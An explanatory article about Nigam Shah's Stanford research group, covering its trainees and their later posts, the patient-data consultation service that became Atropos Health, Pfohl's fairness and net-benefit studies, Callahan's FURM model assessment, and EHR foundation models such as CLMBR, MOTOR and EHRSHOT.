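# Nigam Shah's Stanford group: its trainees, its courses and how its ideas spread

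## The group, its members and where they went

Nigam Shah is a professor of medicine and of biomedical data science at Stanford University and the chief data scientist of Stanford Health Care, the university's hospital system. Holding both jobs lets him try out ideas in a hospital, which many academic researchers cannot do. He qualified as a doctor at Baroda Medical College in India in 1999 and received a PhD from Pennsylvania State University in 2005. He then came to Stanford as a postdoctoral fellow with the informatics researcher Mark Musen and stayed on as a research scientist. He joined the faculty in 2011, according to Stanford University's *Shah Lab*.

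Shah's group studies what a hospital can learn from the records it already keeps. In some of its work, the group answers clinical questions directly, such as which of two treatments did better in patients similar to a given one. It also builds predictive models, and it devotes a good deal of its work to whether a prediction is worth acting on. One product, ChatEHR, lets Stanford's clinicians ask questions about a patient's record in plain language. Roughly 3,000 physicians use it daily, according to a 2026 interview with Shah, HLTH Forward Podcast's *Better Data. Better Care*. It is harder to establish how much of the group's work has spread beyond Stanford. It has spread most visibly through the people who trained or worked with Shah and the companies he helped to found.

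### One patient as data

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital record a hospital keeps of a patient's visits, diagnoses, tests, drugs and notes. Doctors open it one patient at a time. In *Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, Fries (2025) explained to a Stanford class that a data scientist sees a database and can apply the same operation to every patient in it. The record below is invented and far shorter than a real one.

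| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| March 2012 | Clinic visit, age 54. Diagnosis: high blood pressure |
| June 2014 | Blood test: HbA1c (average blood sugar over recent months) 7.4% |
| July 2014 | Prescription: metformin, a diabetes drug |
| February 2016 | Cholesterol test. The doctor's note mentions smoking |
| November 2019 | Emergency admission: heart attack |

One patient's events, listed in time order like this, are called a patient timeline, and most of the group's work starts from such timelines. In this one, nobody entered a diagnosis of diabetes, though the test and the drug make it fairly plain. Such gaps are typical. A phenotype definition is a rule or model that decides from the record whether a patient has a given condition. Here it might be "an HbA1c of 6.5% or more, followed by a diabetes drug".

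A risk model takes the entries up to a chosen date and estimates the probability of a later outcome. In February 2016 it might estimate this patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years at 20%, and the doctor might then prescribe a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. Pfohl's Stanford doctoral thesis, *Recommendations for algorithmic fairness assessments of predictive models in healthcare* (2021), used this decision as a case study.

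Developers build a foundation model by training one large model on a large amount of unlabelled data and then adapting it to many tasks, as Michael Wornow, a doctoral student in the group, explained in an HTN interview (*Michael Wornow, computer science PhD candidate at Stanford University, California*). ChatGPT is a familiar example. Shah's group has trained models of this kind on the records of about two and a half million Stanford patients.

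### Students, staff and colleagues

The people who appear repeatedly on the group's papers hold very different positions. Stephen Pfohl is the clearest example of a student, as the library record of Pfohl's 2021 thesis names Shah as supervisor. Pfohl went on to Google. Google Research's *Stephen Pfohl* lists the job as research scientist in Responsible AI and includes a 2026 publication on race and ethnicity in clinical algorithms. Pfohl's work has stayed close to the thesis, which dealt with the fairness of medical models.

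Shah co-advised two other students with computer scientists. Scott Fleming's other adviser was Emma Brunskill, according to Fleming's website, *Scott Fleming*. Fleming finished in 2024, and a Stanford list of graduates gives the next job as machine learning scientist at SmarterDx, which makes AI software for hospitals. The list runs to 2026 but doesn't date its entries, so Fleming may have changed jobs since. Wornow's other adviser was Christopher Ré, according to *Michael Wornow*, a page from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI. Wornow was in the fifth year of his doctorate when HTN, a health-technology news site, interviewed him.

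Shah was probably Ethan Steinberg's adviser, though no thesis record confirms it. *Realizing the Promise of Foundation Models in Healthcare* (Fries and Steinberg, 2023), a talk given at Stanford in April 2023, lists Steinberg as a PhD candidate in computer science, and HTN lists Steinberg among the students in Shah's lab. No 2026 post is confirmed for Steinberg or Wornow.

Jason Fries joined Shah's group as a research scientist and was never Shah's student. After a 2015 doctorate in computer science at the University of Iowa, Fries spent two years as a postdoctoral scholar in Stanford's computer science department, working part of that time on Snorkel, a system that labels training data with rules instead of by hand. According to Fries's *Curriculum Vitae*, the move to Stanford's biomedical informatics center as a research scientist came in December 2017. Recruits like Fries also brought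 ideas into the group. A 2021 paper by Fries, Steinberg, Fleming, Callahan, Shah and others applied this kind of rule-based labelling to clinical notes. Fries still used the title "Research Scientist, Shah Lab" in May 2025. Fries's personal page at Stanford now lists the title of assistant professor of biomedical data science and of medicine, which matches the affiliations in a 2026 talk, *Innovating at the Intersection of Clinical and Data-Centric AI* (Fries, 2026). Fries is also recruiting postdoctoral fellows, who would begin a second generation.

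Alison Callahan has a background in biology. She received her doctorate from Carleton University in Ottawa in 2014 and did her postdoctoral training at Stanford. An older version of her Stanford University profile, *Alison Callahan*, lists her as an instructor and as a data scientist on the hospital team that Shah leads. The newer version keeps the hospital role but lists her as a research scientist in the Division of Computational Medicine. The medical school's directory lists her as a senior research engineer. None of these entries is dated, so her exact title in 2026 is uncertain.

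Of the six, only Pfohl and Fleming have confirmed posts outside Stanford, both in industry. Two cases are weak evidence of influence, and we can't tell from a job title whether the employer took up any of the group's ideas. Pfohl's case is more suggestive because Pfohl continued to publish in the same line of work after moving to industry.

### From a consultation service to a company

Atropos Health grew out of a service that the group ran for Stanford's own doctors. Randomized trials often leave out people who have several diseases and take many drugs, though such patients make up much of a hospital's daily work. The idea was that where trials and guidelines give no answer, the records of similar past patients might. In 2011 a group of doctors reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that they had used records this way to treat a girl with lupus, which took a lot of manual effort.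 In 2014 Shah and two colleagues proposed a "green button" in the record that would let doctors do this on demand. According to slides from a talk on the project (Duke Clinical Research Institute, 2019), the necessary search engine dates to 2016 and the pilot started in 2017. Shah's own biography dates the service to 2018.

The team built a consultation service rather than a button that gives doctors results directly. Gombar, Callahan and colleagues (2019) argued in *It is time to learn from patients like mine* that records are too incomplete and too biased for software results to go straight to a doctor. They proposed that doctors instead consult a physician trained in informatics, a specialist in the data and a data scientist, much as they would ask a colleague for a second opinion.

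One of their published examples concerns a blood test for free light chains, which are fragments of antibodies. High levels can be a sign of blood cancer. A doctor wanted to know whether patients whose first result is only mildly raised later develop cancer.

*Using aggregate patient data at the bedside via an on-demand consultation service* (Callahan, Gombar and colleagues, 2021) describes the routine for such requests. A request arrived by email, and the informatics physician then talked to the doctor to fix the population, intervention, comparator, outcome and timeframe. For the light-chain question, the population was adults without a history of blood cancer. "Mildly raised" meant a reading of 2.1 to 5.0 for one type of light chain or 2.7 to 5.0 for the other, with a normal ratio between the two. Patients with normal first readings were the comparison group. The outcome was the time to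 a first blood cancer, which the team defined by a list of diagnosis codes.

The data specialist turned such definitions into a search. The team's Advanced Cohort Engine searches millions of patient timelines in under a second, whereas assembling a group of patients with other tools could take weeks. The service could use the records of 3.1 million Stanford patients and two databases of insurance claims, covering 124 million and 53 million people. Claims contain no laboratory results, so a question about light chains needed Stanford's own records. The search found 760 patients with mildly raised readings and 1,012 with normal ones.

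Comparing the two groups directly could have been misleading because the first might have been older or sicker from the start, so the analysis matched similar patients. One method used a propensity score, which estimates from a patient's earlier record how likely they were to belong to one group rather than the other. The analysis also allowed for patients whose records ended early. Patients with raised readings developed blood cancers sooner, and this was still true after matching. The physician and the data scientist usually then wrote a report and went through it with the doctor in person. The published summary of this case gives a p-value but not the size of the difference, which a doctor would need to decide what to do.

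The first 100 requests came from 53 users, 24 of whom came back at least once. The team completed 83 of the requests. The rest failed because data were missing, too few patients fitted, or the question did not suit the methods. Half of the answers took five days or less, although Armitage (2021) describes 72 hours as typical in the Stanford news article *Data-powered consult service shown to help doctors diagnose illness, guide treatments*. Of the completed consultations, 52 guided further research, 17 led to follow-up analyses and 10 changed patient care, with some overlap. Another 27 had no clear consequence.

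The figure of 10 relies on the doctors' own reports. The team counted a consultation as changing care if the doctor said, in the closing conversation, that the findings would alter the treatment of this patient or a similar one in future. The doctors had chosen to use the service, so they were probably inclined to like it. Nobody measured whether patients did better, and Callahan and colleagues call for studies at several hospitals to find out.

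One of the 10 requests involved a child with mononeuritis multiplex, an inflammation of several nerves that is very rare at that age. In the news article, Shah recalls that more than 100 similar cases showed steroids to be effective, and that the doctors put off a series of invasive tests. The paper's account is more cautious. The 118 similar patients had received various treatments, including steroids, and their histories, together with further clinical examination, suggested a condition that follows a viral infection. The child improved on steroids and went home. Another request may have had a more lasting effect. It led the hospital to stop using one blood marker, procalcitonin, to decide whether to order a blood culture, after about 16,000 test results showed that the cut-off in use was not associated with positive cultures.

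To check how far doctors could trust its answers, the team ran its method on pairs of drugs and outcomes that earlier projects had classed as unrelated. It reported an effect in 27 of 137 pairs from one collection and 7 of 42 from another, an error rate of 17 to 20%. Chance alone would give about 5%, so matching evidently left some real differences between patients uncorrected. When the team repeated its treatment comparisons in a second database, 68 to 74% of the results agreed. Callahan and colleagues note that randomized trials agree with one another at a similar rate, 67 to 87%. This is a fair point about consistency, but two databases can share a bias and agree on a wrong answer.

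The cost estimate of about $550 per consultation assumes a team working at its full capacity of 20 a week. *Evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for supporting real-world information needs in healthcare* (2023) reports that the pilot service received only 154 questions between February 2017 and August 2019, little more than one a week. The study used 66 of them to test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A hospital with the same demand and a full-time team would pay several times as much for each answer.

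Atropos Health became an independent company in 2021, with a licence from Stanford for the technology. Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Launching eConsult Service for Community Physicians* lists its founders as Shah, Saurabh Gombar and Brigham Hyde. Hyde became chief executive, and Gombar, who had helped to lead the consultation study, became chief medical officer. Other hospitals can buy the service, while the search engine is free for noncommercial use. The licence makes the software easy to transfer, but not the people who interpret the results, whom the 2019 argument had treated as very important.

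Shah therefore has a financial interest in the idea's success. Shah Lab's *Dr. Nigam H. Shah, MBBS, PhD* states that his three companies have together raised over $100 million. Wikiwand's *Nigam Shah*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, names the other two as Kyron and Prealize Health and lists him on the boards of Prealize and Atropos. Neither source gives the size of his stake. He, Callahan and two colleagues are also the named inventors on a Stanford-owned patent filing for fast searches of patient records.

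Evidence from outside this circle is scarce. The lab's biography mentions that the service came up in testimony to Congress. According to Shah Lab's *Informatics Consultation Service at Stanford*, the witness was Patricia Brennan, then director of the National Library of Medicine, which had helped pay for the research. Health IT Outcomes' *Atropos Health And Guidehouse Launch Point-Of-Care Clinical Decision Support Solution*, an undated company announcement, describes a product, developed with a consulting firm, that brings evidence from patient records into doctors' daily workflow. The idea has therefore reached the market, but such an announcement cannot establish how many doctors outside Stanford ask such questions or whether the answers change what they do.

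## Judging a model by the care it changes: Pfohl and Callahan

A risk model produces estimates for thousands of patients, and a hospital has to decide in advance whether those estimates are worth having. Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy. Pfohl and Callahan both thought this insufficient, because a prediction helps a patient only if someone acts on it, and only if the level of risk that prompts action is sensible. Pfohl applied this idea to fairness between groups of patients, and Callahan applied it to choosing which models Stanford's hospital should install.

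### Calibration, thresholds and net benefit

A model is well calibrated if its estimated risks match the observed ones, so that about 10% of the patients given a 10% risk have the outcome. A model can rank patients perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for example if its estimates are double everyone's real risk. Calibration matters because doctors act when the estimated risk is above a decision threshold, for instance by prescribing a statin. If the estimates are too high, doctors will treat some people whose real risk is below the threshold.

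The choice of threshold reveals how a doctor weighs benefit against harm. Among ten patients with a risk of 10%, one will have the outcome and nine will not. A doctor who is only just willing to treat them must think that nine unnecessary treatments do as much harm as one needed treatment does good. In general, one unnecessary treatment costs t/(1 − t) of the benefit of a needed one, where t is the threshold. Net benefit uses this ratio to put correct and wrong alerts on one scale:

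NB = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here TP is the number of patients the model flags correctly, FP the number it flags wrongly, and n the number of all patients.

Among 1,000 patients, a model with a threshold of 10% might flag 60 who go on to have the outcome and 270 who do not. Its net benefit is 0.060 − 0.270 × 0.1/0.9, or 0.030, which is equivalent to finding 30 of the 1,000 patients with no false alarms. If a developer raises this group's threshold to 20% so that its error rates match another group's, the model might flag 40 patients correctly and 120 wrongly. The treatment's benefits and harms have not changed, so a false alarm still subtracts one ninth of what a correct alert adds. Net benefit falls to 0.040 − 0.013, or about 0.027.

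The loss comes from the 170 patients with estimates between 10% and 20%. Twenty of them, about 12%, had the outcome, so they were worth treating by the doctor's own standard. After the change, the model misses 20 more patients but raises 150 fewer false alarms, so its accuracy rises by 13 percentage points even though its net benefit falls.

This measure comes from outside Shah's group, from decision curve analysis, an established method for comparing models over a range of thresholds. Pfohl's contribution was to use it to test claims about fairness.

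### What fairness penalties cost

Pfohl started by working with Marafino and colleagues to train a heart-risk model with more even error rates across race and gender groups (*Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*, 2018). Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah then measured how such corrections affect a model's predictions (*An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, 2020).

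They used hospital admissions of 198,644 patients at Stanford, insurance claims for about 8.1 million people, and intensive care records of 26,170 patients in Boston. The Stanford and claims models predicted a stay of a week or more and readmission within 30 days, and the Stanford models also predicted death in hospital. The intensive care models predicted death and length of stay. The team compared groups by age, sex, and race or ethnicity, except that the claims data lacked race and ethnicity. This made 25 combinations of database, outcome and grouping.

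For each combination, the team trained a neural network in the ordinary way and then again with a penalty. Ordinary training minimises a loss, which measures how far the predictions miss. The penalised version minimises loss + λR, where R measures how much the predictions differ between groups and λ sets how much this counts. The penalties came from three definitions of fairness:

- Demographic parity means that every group has the same spread of predictions.
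- Equal opportunity means that the spread is the same among patients who had the outcome.
- Equalized odds means that it is the same among patients who had the outcome and also among those who did not.

Without a penalty, the models worked better for some groups than for others. The AUROC measures the chance that a patient who has the outcome received a higher estimate than a patient who does not. For readmission at Stanford, it was 0.78 for Asian patients and 0.66 for Black patients, although calibration was close in every group. Penalties for equal opportunity or equalized odds, with few exceptions, made predictions worse for all groups, and stronger penalties did more damage. They generally worsened calibration too. Demographic parity had more mixed effects, and in one case it raised the AUROC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. Pfohl and colleagues warned that using penalties might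 exaggerate the loss in performance, compared with methods that impose fairness as a fixed constraint.

Worse predictions do not always mean worse care, so Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied a particular decision, whether to start a statin, in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*. US guidelines class ten-year cardiovascular risk as intermediate from 7.5% and high from 20%. The team trained models on insurance claims for people aged 40 to 75 with no history of cardiovascular disease or statin use. They used statistical weights to account for the many people who drop out of such data within ten years.

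The team compared ordinary training on all patients with several alternatives, including a separate model for each group, penalties for differences between groups, and training aimed at whichever group had the worst results. They scored the models with a version of net benefit, assuming that a statin cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion, 27.5%. The results depend on this simplification.

No alternative consistently beat ordinary training. Some did better for some groups, but only because they were better calibrated, and the advantage disappeared once the team adjusted every model's thresholds for calibration errors. Strong penalties for unequal error rates lowered net benefit in every group. They distorted the risk estimates, so a predicted risk of 7.5% no longer matched the actual risk. Adjusting the thresholds recovered most of the lost benefit but made the error rates unequal again.

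A sound model can have unequal error rates across groups. If heart attacks are more common in one group, a well-calibrated model will flag a larger share of that group at any given threshold, both among people who go on to have a heart attack and among those who never do. In this study, both rates were highest for Black patients and lowest for Asian patients, the same order as the groups' rates of disease. Pfohl and colleagues advise developers to find the best-fitting calibrated model for each group and to set thresholds by the benefits and harms of treatment. They don't assume that ordinary training achieves calibration. Their own unpenalised model overestimated risk, and a light penalty happened to improve its calibration.

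In the Stanford HAI brief *Promoting Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Risk Prediction* (2022), Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah used the 2020 comparison to advise policymakers. They want governments to give developers incentives to involve patient groups and civil society organisations in designing models. They also say that in some settings the law may need to keep a human in the decision, and it may be better not to use an algorithm at all. Their claim that no technical solution to unfairness avoids a loss of accuracy is too strong, because one penalty in the 2020 study improved predictions for Black patients and the team had not tested constrained methods.

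*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review of what happens when developers optimise too hard for a chosen metric, notes that the 2022 study gives clear recommendations, unlike most of the papers reviewed. Other researchers have also moved from error rates towards consequences. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) proposes comparing each group's net benefit before and after a model comes into use, and raising it for the group where it is lowest. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, assessed a calculator for urinary tract infections by patients' outcomes as well as by its predictions. Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*, built net benefit into model training.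 Net benefit was already a standard tool, so the resemblance doesn't show that any of them took the idea from Pfohl.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

All of this assumes that the record correctly shows who had the outcome. Suppose doctors miss a third of the cases in one group. If the model gives some patients in that group a 10% risk and 10% of them have a recorded case, it looks perfectly calibrated, but their true rate is 15%. A similar problem affected a widely used algorithm that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019, which used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for illness. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed, even though its cost predictions were sound.

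Pfohl and colleagues accept this objection and restrict their claim to outcomes that the data capture equally well in every group. For other outcomes, they follow Obermeyer's advice to find out how the error arises and then check the model against another measure that plausibly does not share it. This is a good answer when such a measure exists, but for a disease that doctors failed to diagnose, the record may contain nothing better, and developers would need a separate study that tested everybody. The statin study assumes, without testing, that claims data record heart attacks and strokes equally well across groups. Equalising error rates would not solve the problem either, because developers calculate those rates from the same faulty records.

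A model that gives every member of a group the group's average risk is perfectly calibrated for that group but useless for deciding which members to treat. Pfohl and colleagues also acknowledge this, so they ask for a good fit as well as calibration.

### The same question at Google

Pfohl's list of publications from the years at Google includes a 2024 paper on biased outcome labels, written with Vishwali Mhasawade and Alexander D'Amour. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) challenged the common practice of measuring a model's performance separately for each group and treating any gap as a sign of unfairness. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It shows that even the best possible predictor will generally have such gaps when the groups differ in health,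 and that collecting more data won't remove them.

The authors suggest finding out where a gap between groups comes from. Suppose a model predicts less well for older patients and one group is older than the rest. An analyst can reweight the whole population until its ages match that group's, and compare again. If the gap disappears, age explains it. The analyst can do the same with all of the model's inputs. If a gap still remains and the model doesn't use group membership, patients with identical inputs have different risks in different groups, and the model will be miscalibrated for some of them.

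The team tried this on simulated data and on a US census survey, where the models predicted who earned more than $50,000 and who had public health insurance. The survey's other information explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups for income than for insurance. For insurance, adding race and ethnicity to the model improved predictions for nearly every group. Pfohl and colleagues point out that a model that predicts poorly can still pass the check. If the data leave out some kinds of people, neither the usual comparison nor the new one is reliable without assumptions about who is missing.

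Much of this continues the Stanford work. The paper cites the 2022 study to support its starting assumption, that accurate prediction for each group serves that group's interests, and it again treats equal error rates as a poor guide. The causal diagrams, the analysis of people missing from the data and the reweighting are new, though the reweighting builds on a method by Tiffany Cai and colleagues. The 15 authors include one from Stanford, Sanmi Koyejo, but not Shah. This is fairly good evidence that Pfohl kept using the approach after leaving the group and found collaborators elsewhere. But the survey data contain no patient records, so the paper doesn't establish that hospitals evaluate their models any differently.

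In 2026 Pfohl and others published a three-page roadmap in *Nature Health* on the use of race and ethnicity in clinical algorithms. According to the abstract on Google Research's page, removing race and ethnicity is feasible but requires careful evaluation of each change, along with efforts to address the underlying disparities. The 2025 simulations help to explain this caution, since leaving out group membership generally made predictions worse unless the other information already accounted for the differences. The roadmap is about what information a model should use, whereas Pfohl's work at Stanford mostly compared ways of training a model and setting its threshold.

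Practice has moved in the same direction, including in estimating heart risk, Pfohl's case study. Race-free equations called PREVENT became the rule in March 2026, according to *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor's opinion piece in Undark. The American Heart Association developed them, so they are not a product of the Stanford research. Abdalla, James and colleagues warn in *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence* (2026) that removing race is not enough, because biased historical data still influence the model.

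### The hospital's assessment of its models

The statin study assumes that doctors can treat everyone above the threshold. Hospitals often lack the staff to respond to every alert, a problem that Callahan's work addresses. In *Standing on FURM ground*, Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues (2024) describe an assessment that Stanford Health Care requires for every AI system proposed for use there. FURM stands for fair, useful and reliable AI models. Callahan is the first author, and the team also includes Shah, doctors, ethicists and engineers.

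In the first of three stages, the team works out whether the hospital should want the model. It defines the problem, simulates how much good the model could do with the available staff, and projects costs and income. It also interviews developers, clinicians and patient representatives about ethical concerns. In the second stage, the team works out how to train and test the model, how to connect it to the hospital's systems, and who will pay for it and be responsible for it. In the third, the team plans how to measure the model's effects. The model first runs silently, making predictions that clinicians do not see. It then goes live, sometimes as a randomised trial, and the team continues to monitor it.

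The published example is a model for peripheral arterial disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs and can lead to amputation. Doctors often discover it late. The model flags patients aged 50 or over who are likely to have the disease, and they then have a test comparing blood pressure at the ankle and the arm. The team expected the model to affect about 1,400 patients a year.

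For the simulation, the team gave each possible result a value. A healthy patient who receives no treatment scores 1, and a patient without the disease who gets drugs scores 0.95. Severe disease scores 0.68 with surgery and 0.60 without. The team then compared two ways of using the model. In one, nurses review the estimates and refer patients to a specialist. In the other, doctors see an alert during a visit but might ignore it.

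The value of a more accurate model depended on how many patients the specialist could see and whether doctors read the alerts. When the specialist could see only two patients a day, there was no point in having nurses review more than about three. If nurses reviewed more than that, it also made little difference which of the three candidate models the hospital used. When alerts went to doctors, the most accurate model did better than flagging every patient only if doctors read more than about 40% of the alerts.

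The assessment also raised other concerns. The developers hoped to find missed cases among women and non-white patients, but Callahan's first look at the data suggested that most of the patients would be white. Much of the projected profit came from testing people who did not have the disease. These false alarms lower net benefit but earn the hospital money, and the report warned that insurers might object. It still recommended going ahead.

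By the time of the paper, the team had completed the first stage for six proposals:

| Proposed use | Patients a year | Projected finances | Went forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for peripheral arterial disease | about 1,400 | Pays for itself | Yes |
| Improving documentation and billing codes | about 35,000 | Pays for itself | Yes |
| Measuring calcium in heart arteries from CT scans | about 5,800 | Pays for itself | No |
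| Avoiding emergency visits by cancer patients | about 700 | Needs outside support | No |
| Detecting a severe type of heart attack in the emergency department | about 150 | Needs outside support | No |
| Identifying sepsis acquired in hospital | about 2,700 | Needs outside support | No |

Two of the six proposals went forward. The heart attack model would have helped too few patients to justify its cost, and the plan for cancer patients needed full-time nurses for a fairly small group. One of the two that went forward was an administrative tool, and ethics reviewers noted that it could increase patients' bills. A committee of hospital leaders uses the assessments to allocate staff and money, but the figures are forecasts, and Callahan and colleagues do not report whether any patients did better.

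There is little evidence that hospitals outside Stanford have used the assessment. The team published its templates and simulation software and offered to help other hospitals, but it named none that had carried out the assessment. The assessment would not be easy to copy, because only the simulation exists as software and the rest takes interviews, expert judgement and access to a hospital's accounts. Callahan and colleagues also published the framework in *NEJM Catalyst*, a journal about how to organise health care, which gave it a wider audience. Stanford HAI's *Making AI Work for Health Care* presents the framework as guidance for other providers, but the use it describes is at Stanford Health Care.

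Other institutions have also made frameworks. Duke University had one before FURM, and Wells, Nguyen and McWilliams (2025) have since published another in *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)*, arguing that existing ones often lack practical guidance. Some parts of FURM are common to many hospitals but did not originate at Stanford. The FURM paper takes silent trials, for example, from an earlier protocol for intensive care, although Pfohl co-wrote a 2025 article introducing an international group that promotes them.

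## Shared models and tests built on patient records: Steinberg, Fries, Wornow and Fleming

Steinberg, Fries, Wornow and Fleming have helped to build models and benchmarks, which are easier to share than Stanford's assessment of AI systems. Another hospital can download a trained model, and researchers elsewhere can run a benchmark once they have permission to use the data.

### Learning from whole timelines

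A hospital may hold millions of patient timelines but few examples of a disease that doctors want to predict. In *Language Models Are An Effective Representation Learning Technique For Electronic Health Record*, Steinberg, Jung and colleagues (2020) addressed this problem with a method from language processing. They treated each timeline as a document, with codes for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and tests as its words, and trained a neural network to predict which codes would come next. To predict them well, the network has to condense a patient's history into a list of numbers, called a representation, which a much simpler model can use to predict a particular outcome.

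The team called the method CLMBR and tried it on the records of 3.4 million Stanford patients. Across five outcomes, including death in hospital and transfer to intensive care, its AUROC was on average 3.5% higher than that of standard methods. When few records were available to train the final model, the average gain was 19%.

The next code in a record usually concerns something that happens soon, but doctors often want to know about a disease that may be years away. In *MOTOR*, Steinberg, Fries and colleagues (2023) therefore trained a network to predict the time until later events. The network takes dated codes as input, such as those for the high blood pressure, blood test and metformin of the invented patient at the start. After each event, it updates its representation of everything recorded so far and uses it to estimate when each of 8,192 other codes will next appear.

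The model divides the future into periods and estimates a hazard for each one, meaning the rate at which an event occurs among patients who have not yet had it. For event k in period p, the hazard λ comes from

log λ = M(p) · β(k)

where M(p) is a list of numbers describing the patient in that period and β(k) is a list describing the event. This makes the model cheap to adapt. For a new outcome, a developer can keep the large network as it is and estimate only a new β from labelled examples. Developers can also retrain the whole network, which takes longer and did slightly better on most of the tasks.

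### Patients whose follow-up ends early

MOTOR can use a patient's record even if it ends before the outcome is known. For example, a developer may want to predict strokes within five years, but one patient moves away after three years without a stroke. MOTOR can still learn from those three years, whereas a model that requires a yes-or-no answer at five years could include the patient only by guessing the outcome.

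With a constant hazard λ, the chance of going U years without the event is e^(−λU). The model is trained to find hazards that make the recorded histories likely. A patient who leaves after U years without the event contributes a factor of e^(−λU), and one who has the event at that point contributes λe^(−λU). The patient who moved away had a 94% chance of going three years without a stroke if the hazard was 0.02 a year, and a 55% chance if it was 0.2. Those three years therefore favour the lower hazard, and they can be used in training without knowing what happened after the move.

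This works only if leaving is unrelated to risk. If patients tend to leave because they are getting sicker, the estimates will be too low. MOTOR also treats death as an ordinary end of follow-up, as though the patient might still have had a stroke later. That can exaggerate the risk of stroke for people who are likely to die of something else. Steinberg and colleagues acknowledge that treating death this way may not suit every setting.

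### What MOTOR gained

The team trained one version on Stanford records, from a collection of 2.7 million patients, and another on insurance claims for up to 55 million people. It tested both on 19 tasks. Six were diagnoses such as heart attack, lupus and pancreatic cancer, and 13 were conditions mentioned in radiology notes. The team removed the codes for the six diagnoses from the training targets so these tasks would be new to the model.

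The main measure of MOTOR's performance was the time-dependent C statistic, which resembles the AUROC but accounts for when events happen. It reflects how often the model gives a higher risk to a patient who has the event at a given time than to one who is still free of it. MOTOR improved on the best earlier methods by 4.6% on average. For heart attacks at Stanford, it scored 0.887, against 0.836 for the strongest competitor, a random survival forest, which combines many decision trees. MOTOR needed only 5% of the labelled data to match that competitor.

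These are gains in ranking patients. The team also checked calibration but did not calculate net benefit, so the results do not show how much better a doctor's decisions would be.

MOTOR also did fairly well on another hospital's records, from MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients admitted to intensive care or the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. More than half of the features MOTOR had learned from at Stanford were missing there. After adaptation, it still scored 0.828 for pancreatic cancer, against 0.748 for the best model trained from scratch on the Boston data. For heart attack the scores were 0.850 and 0.820, and for celiac disease they were practically the same.

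Steinberg and colleagues offered researchers the version trained on Stanford records but withheld the one trained on insurance claims, partly because they feared misuse. The terms forbid using the released model to guide medical care.

### EHRSHOT, a public test with a public model

Researchers elsewhere could not easily check results like these, because few groups had released either their models or full patient histories. The MIMIC dataset covers patients who came through the emergency department or intensive care, so it leaves out most people's ordinary care. In *EHRSHOT*, Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) published the coded timelines of 6,739 Stanford patients, with 41.6 million events from all departments. They removed names and other identifying details, left out doctors' notes, and required users to sign an agreement.

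EHRSHOT has 15 prediction tasks in four groups: hospital operations (such as readmission within 30 days), abnormal laboratory results, new diagnoses and chest X-ray findings. It also comes with CLMBR-T-base, a newer version of CLMBR trained on 2.57 million Stanford patients.

The benchmark measures how well a model learns from a few examples. A developer gives it, for example, eight patients who had the outcome and eight who did not, tests it on other patients, then repeats this with more examples. Wornow and colleagues compared CLMBR-T-base with a simple method that counts how often each code appears in a record and feeds the counts to a set of decision trees. With up to 64 examples of each kind, CLMBR-T-base did better in all four groups of tasks. With more than 64, counting codes worked better for predicting new diagnoses.

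Wornow and colleagues suggest that this may be because CLMBR-T-base learned to predict the next code, while the diagnosis tasks require predictions a year ahead. MOTOR was designed to avoid this weakness. They also suggest that when a few codes point strongly to a disease, a simple model can find them without pretraining on millions of other patients' records.

Some of the tests are small. Only 13 patients in the test set for celiac disease had the condition, so a model's score on it depends heavily on chance. The tests cover less than 1% of the patients in Stanford's database, and the team chose those patients to suit the tasks.

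### The Stanford model at SickKids

The most direct evidence that a model from Shah's group can work elsewhere comes from The Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto. Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024) tested CLMBR-T-base there and on MIMIC-IV in *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*. The Toronto test was demanding because the model was trained in California and the typical patient in the Toronto study was a seven-year-old Canadian.

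The researchers used one admission each for 37,960 children at SickKids and 44,055 adults in Boston. For most tasks, the models made their predictions at midnight on the day of admission. The eight outcomes were death in hospital, a stay of at least a week, readmission within 30 days and five dangerous laboratory results, such as very low blood sugar.

The study compared two versions of the Stanford model with decision trees trained on each hospital's own data. One version was left unchanged, with only a small model added for each task, and the other was trained further on local timelines.

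| Model | Mean AUROC, SickKids | Mean AUROC, Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees trained on local data | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Stanford model, unchanged | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| Stanford model, with further local training | 0.901 | 0.848 |

The unchanged model's advantage could have been due to chance (p = 0.18 in Toronto and 0.23 in Boston). After further training, the advantage was statistically significant at both hospitals. The Stanford model was also better calibrated than the decision trees, with or without the extra training. But the decision trees were still the best at predicting long stays at both hospitals.

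After further local training, the model needed 128 labelled patients per task to match decision trees trained on all the available examples, more than a hundred times as many.

A large hospital could also train its own foundation model. When the researchers did this, the resulting models were about as accurate as the adapted Stanford one, but the Stanford model needed 60 to 90% fewer local patients to match them. This matters most to hospitals without millions of records, although they may also lack the computers and staff for further training. Each hospital must also convert its records to the common format that the model uses. Even then, the Stanford model ignored codes that were not in its vocabulary, and at SickKids it processed about half as many events as a locally trained model.

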